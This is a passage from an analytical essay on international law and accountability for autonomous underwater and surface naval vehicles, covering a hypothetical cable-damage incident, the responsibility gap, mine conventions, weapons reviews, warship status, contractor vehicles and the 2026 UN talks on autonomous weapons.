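| 09:10 | B's officer posts a clearance job | The officer | Shared job list |
| 09:12 | The vehicle claims the job. Nobody has entered A's caveat in its software | An officer from A watching the list | Claim message and software settings |
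| 11:40 | The vehicle, out of contact, calculates that it is 60 metres from the cable and sets off the charge right beside it | Nobody | The vehicle's own log |

A navigation error of 60 metres is normal after nearly six hours under water, so the 50-metre zone was too narrow from the start. B's officer came closest to giving an order, but may have lacked the authority to assign the task. A's staff launched a vehicle that could break A's own caveat. Everyone who could have prevented the damage had made their decisions before the charge went off.

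N could bring claims against both states. The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, says belligerents "shall take care to avoid damage" to cables that don't exclusively serve them. This is a duty of care, so damage alone doesn't prove a breach, but a 50-metre zone around a cable is good evidence of carelessness when the planner should have allowed for a 100-metre error.

A would have difficulty passing the whole claim to B. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a lent organ's conduct counts as the borrowing state's when the organ acts under that state's exclusive direction and control. Tactical control is much less than that. B would still answer for its officer's decision to post the job. N could claim from either state, but it couldn't collect the full repair cost from each.

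This is almost certainly not a war crime, because nobody meant to hit the cable. Disciplinary action is more likely. B's navy could punish its officer for exceeding the delegated authority, and A's navy could punish the people who set the zone and left out the caveat, but neither could punish the other's staff.

Explaining the accident could be the hardest part, since A and B each have only some of the records and N has no general right to see them. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. The vehicle's log might also be lost with the vehicle. States that share a team should agree beforehand on a common clock, a joint copy of the job list, and a form of report they can release to an injured neutral. Before it dives, the vehicle could also send a 64-bit receipt naming the job and the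 approving officer. That would take less than a second over standard JANUS, and a missing approval would show up before the explosion.

### Whether autonomy leaves a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some acts of machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their users can predict those acts. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer doesn't choose the target, the commander doesn't control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

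The usual argument for holding the commander responsible is that the commander chose to deploy the system. An officer who knows that a vehicle's position may be wrong by 100 metres, and sends it to set off charges 60 metres from a cable, is responsible for taking that risk, even if the officer couldn't predict the particular error. Artillery commanders are likewise responsible for their fire, although they don't know where each shell will land.

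How well this reply works depends on what the commander knew. If the manufacturer had promised an error of 0.04% of distance travelled and the true figure was 0.3%, the commander would have expected an error of about 13 metres and could reasonably have thought a 50-metre zone was generous. Blame would then move to whoever accepted the manufacturer's figure without testing it. In a third version, A's software uses a newer list of job types than B's, so a job that B's officer posted as "inspect" reaches the vehicle as "clear". Each program works as designed, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them against each other. This version comes closest to a real gap in accountability, though the cause is poor management of software versions more than autonomy.

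Criminal law leaves a wider gap. A commander's liability for subordinates' crimes requires a subordinate who committed one, and a robot can't commit a crime, so the commander would have to be guilty directly. Suppose an officer launches an armed AUV knowing that it mistakes one friendly or neutral submarine in ten for an enemy, and it sinks a neutral one. The launch was reckless, and some war crimes tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt. But the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and knowing about a 10% risk may not qualify. The reply that commanders answer for deployment is therefore much more persuasive for military discipline than for war crimes.

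Human control wouldn't necessarily close this gap. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. People made every decision, yet no one stood trial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. During the UN talks on autonomous weapons, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible, according to a UN transcript. Human control does make that easier to determine, but so would requiring a named person to certify the system's error rates before launch, which would work even when the vehicle is out of contact.

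### The 1907 mine convention and the naval manuals

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 already deals with weapons that go on operating after people lose control of them. It sets three technical limits:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

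The CAPTOR mine, a moored capsule that releases a torpedo, has to meet the last two limits if the convention covers it. It may not, because CAPTOR fires on sound rather than contact. The same doubt applies to the influence mines that Iran reportedly laid at Hormuz. The convention also applies only if every belligerent is a party, and Iran signed it but never ratified it. However, the convention's principles can apply even where the convention itself does not. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken those principles by laying mines off Nicaragua without warning shipping.

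The one-hour rule doesn't directly cover an armed AUV, which is neither drifting nor a contact mine. But the danger is similar. A mine drifting at 1 knot moves less than 2 kilometres in an hour, while an AUV at 3 knots travels 33 kilometres in six hours without contact. If an AUV remained under control while following its program, as a navy might argue, a drifting mine with a timer would also be under control, and the rule would mean very little. One hour after the last contact would be a sensible default limit for keeping an AUV's weapon live, although a navy could justify a shorter limit near neutral shipping.

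The San Remo Manual of 1994 updates such rules. It applies the one-hour limit to free-floating mines generally and allows them only against military objectives. Belligerents must also record where they lay mines, which Iran may have failed to do if US officials were right that it had lost track of some. After the fighting, each side must do its utmost to remove its own mines. This partly supports Iran's statement that clearing Hormuz was its responsibility, but a duty to clear mines doesn't entitle a state to leave them in place or to stop others from protecting their ships.

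The San Remo Manual says that a few of its provisions might go beyond existing law. The Newport Manual of 2023, written by legal scholars working with the US Naval War College, aims to state only existing law. Neither manual is binding, but both are useful to a navy's lawyers when treaties more than a century old don't mention the vehicle in question.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article covers naval weapons, even though many of the protocol's rules on attacks apply only where civilians on land are at risk. Britain, France and Italy are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results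 of their reviews.

One difficulty in applying Article 36 to robot teams is deciding what to review. In September 2026 a UN expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that this could include sensors that are merely capable of contributing to an attack. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can operate without.

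Sari says it isn't clear whether states intended the wider reading. That reading would be an improvement for submarine hunting because it could cover unarmed sonar AUVs, which US weapons policy leaves out. But reviewing every glider that might pass on a contact would be excessive, so the duty to review should begin when a navy plans to let crews fire based on a robot team's tracks.

The other difficulty is that a legal review of each software update could take longer than the update itself. The US Navy says it can retrain mine-recognition software in days. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the UN expert group, called for new reviews only when a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That is reasonable, but someone has to measure the effect before deciding that it is insignificant. A navy could set a fixed test, such as running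 each update on the same few hundred images, and require a legal review if the error rate changes by more than an agreed amount.

### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of the armed forces that bears their markings, is under a commissioned officer's command, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A USV can have the markings and a commander ashore, so the argument is about whether it meets the crew requirement.

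On a strict reading, the law of the sea's definition of a warship excludes any vessel without a crew aboard. The opposing view is that the crew requirement exists to make sure disciplined people control the ship, which they can do from another ship or a building on land. This argument is fairly convincing for a USV with a constant radio link and a named watch team, but much less so for an AUV that nobody can contact for six hours.

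Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship matters most if it is armed, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights such as stopping and capturing merchant ships. Warship status matters less for protection in peacetime. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives complete immunity from other states' jurisdiction to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service, and this rule doesn't mention a crew. An unarmed survey vehicle could qualify if it counts as a ship, but the convention doesn't define "ship".

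In December 2016, a boat from a Chinese naval vessel picked up a US Navy underwater glider about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the American survey ship *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back. China described it as an unidentified device that it had removed for the safety of shipping. It returned the glider five days later but never conceded that the glider had immunity, so the incident is weak evidence of what the law is. The incident does show that a small uncrewed robot is easy to take, and that taking one causes a much smaller crisis than seizing a crewed ship.

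In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had used electronic warfare to intercept a REMUS 600, a mine-hunting and survey AUV, in the Strait of Hormuz, and that experts were retrieving its data (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*). US Central Command denied the claim and said it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets". The word "operational" might exclude a vehicle that the Navy had already written off.

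Iran later called the vehicle a Mk 18 Kingfish. This doesn't necessarily contradict its identification as a REMUS 600, because the Kingfish is the US Navy's version of that model. There is no public confirmation that Iran found the vehicle, where it did so, or whether the vehicle was still running.

If the two countries were still in an armed conflict, peacetime immunity wouldn't protect the vehicle, whether or not it counted as a warship, because a belligerent may capture its enemy's military equipment. The location of the capture could matter, because belligerents may not carry out captures in neutral waters, and part of the strait lies in Oman's territorial sea. The best evidence of the vehicle's position might be its own log, which Iran would now have.

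### Companies that hunt submarines for Britain

Ownership is less straightforward in Atlantic Net, the part of Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme that would buy submarine surveillance as a service. Under the model the Royal Navy proposed to industry in 2025, companies would own and operate the vehicles and the navy would oversee them. Equipment that companies have demonstrated for the programme includes remote operations centres with AI analysis (Kusier, 2026, *Royal Navy advances hybrid fleet transformation with autonomous anti-submarine warfare demonstrations*). No public contract yet shows who could order a vehicle to stop, who keeps its data, or who pays if it damages something.

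Buying a service could get sensors into the water sooner and make the company pay for repairs, but the vehicles may lose their legal protection. A glider that a company owns and operates isn't a warship, and on the plain wording of the law of the sea convention it isn't an immune government ship either. Russia could pick one up in the North Atlantic and have a better legal argument than China had in 2016. Britain could reduce this risk by chartering the vehicles and putting a naval officer in charge of them, but that would remove part of the reason for hiring a company.

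In a war, contractor vehicles would lose the protection of civilian ships without gaining the rights of warships. The San Remo Manual treats a merchant vessel that assists the enemy's intelligence gathering as a military objective. Staff who send a submarine's position to a frigate for an immediate attack, such as technicians at a control centre in Aberdeen, may also be taking a direct part in hostilities. That would make them lawful targets while they do it, and they should know about this risk before they accept the job.

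Britain couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing to the contract. The International Law Commission's articles attribute a company's conduct to the state when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Holding individuals accountable is harder. A navy can discipline its officers for ignoring faults in a sonar classifier, but it may only be able to fine a supplier. "Naval oversight" should therefore mean an officer on watch with the authority to stop a vehicle, immediate access to its logs, and advance notice of software changes. A monthly performance report would be far too little if crews may fire on the basis of the company's tracks.

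### The 2026 UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. Its expert group's September report set out elements of a possible agreement. The convention's review conference then had to decide in November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law adequate, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. *Russia and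 the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed in the final hours. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had wanted negotiations to begin immediately (ICRC, 2026) and regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

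The expert group's description covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target on their own "in a way that results in loss of life". An armed AUV that chooses which submarine to attack clearly fits. A robot that destroys mines probably doesn't, since its intended target is an object with nobody inside, though its charge might kill a diver. The earlier draft was broader, because it said a system could be covered even if it was used only to destroy objects.

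Even the Red Cross's stricter proposals would leave room for autonomous attacks on submarines. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. An enemy submarine fits that description, but a sonar classifier would put a neutral submarine in the same category, so the limit wouldn't prevent the most serious mistake, an attack on a neutral vessel. The paper also defends requirements for traceability, explainability and human judgment, which would help more.

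NATO members don't agree on what human judgment requires. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record that the text's references to control create no new legal standard and don't demand constant direct control. Constant control of a submerged vehicle is impossible. The 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) proposed more practical measures: limits on a weapon's area, duration and number of attacks, a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission, and a way to deactivate it in time or have it deactivate itself. A vehicle that claims a job within limits its commander has approved could satisfy all of these, but not if it can add "attack" to its own list of permitted jobs.

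No new treaty is likely to bind these systems before 2029, and the states with the largest navies may never accept one. A multinational team that sails before then will have to set the rules in its own orders, including who must approve a vehicle's use of a weapon and which country must explain an incident to a neutral state.
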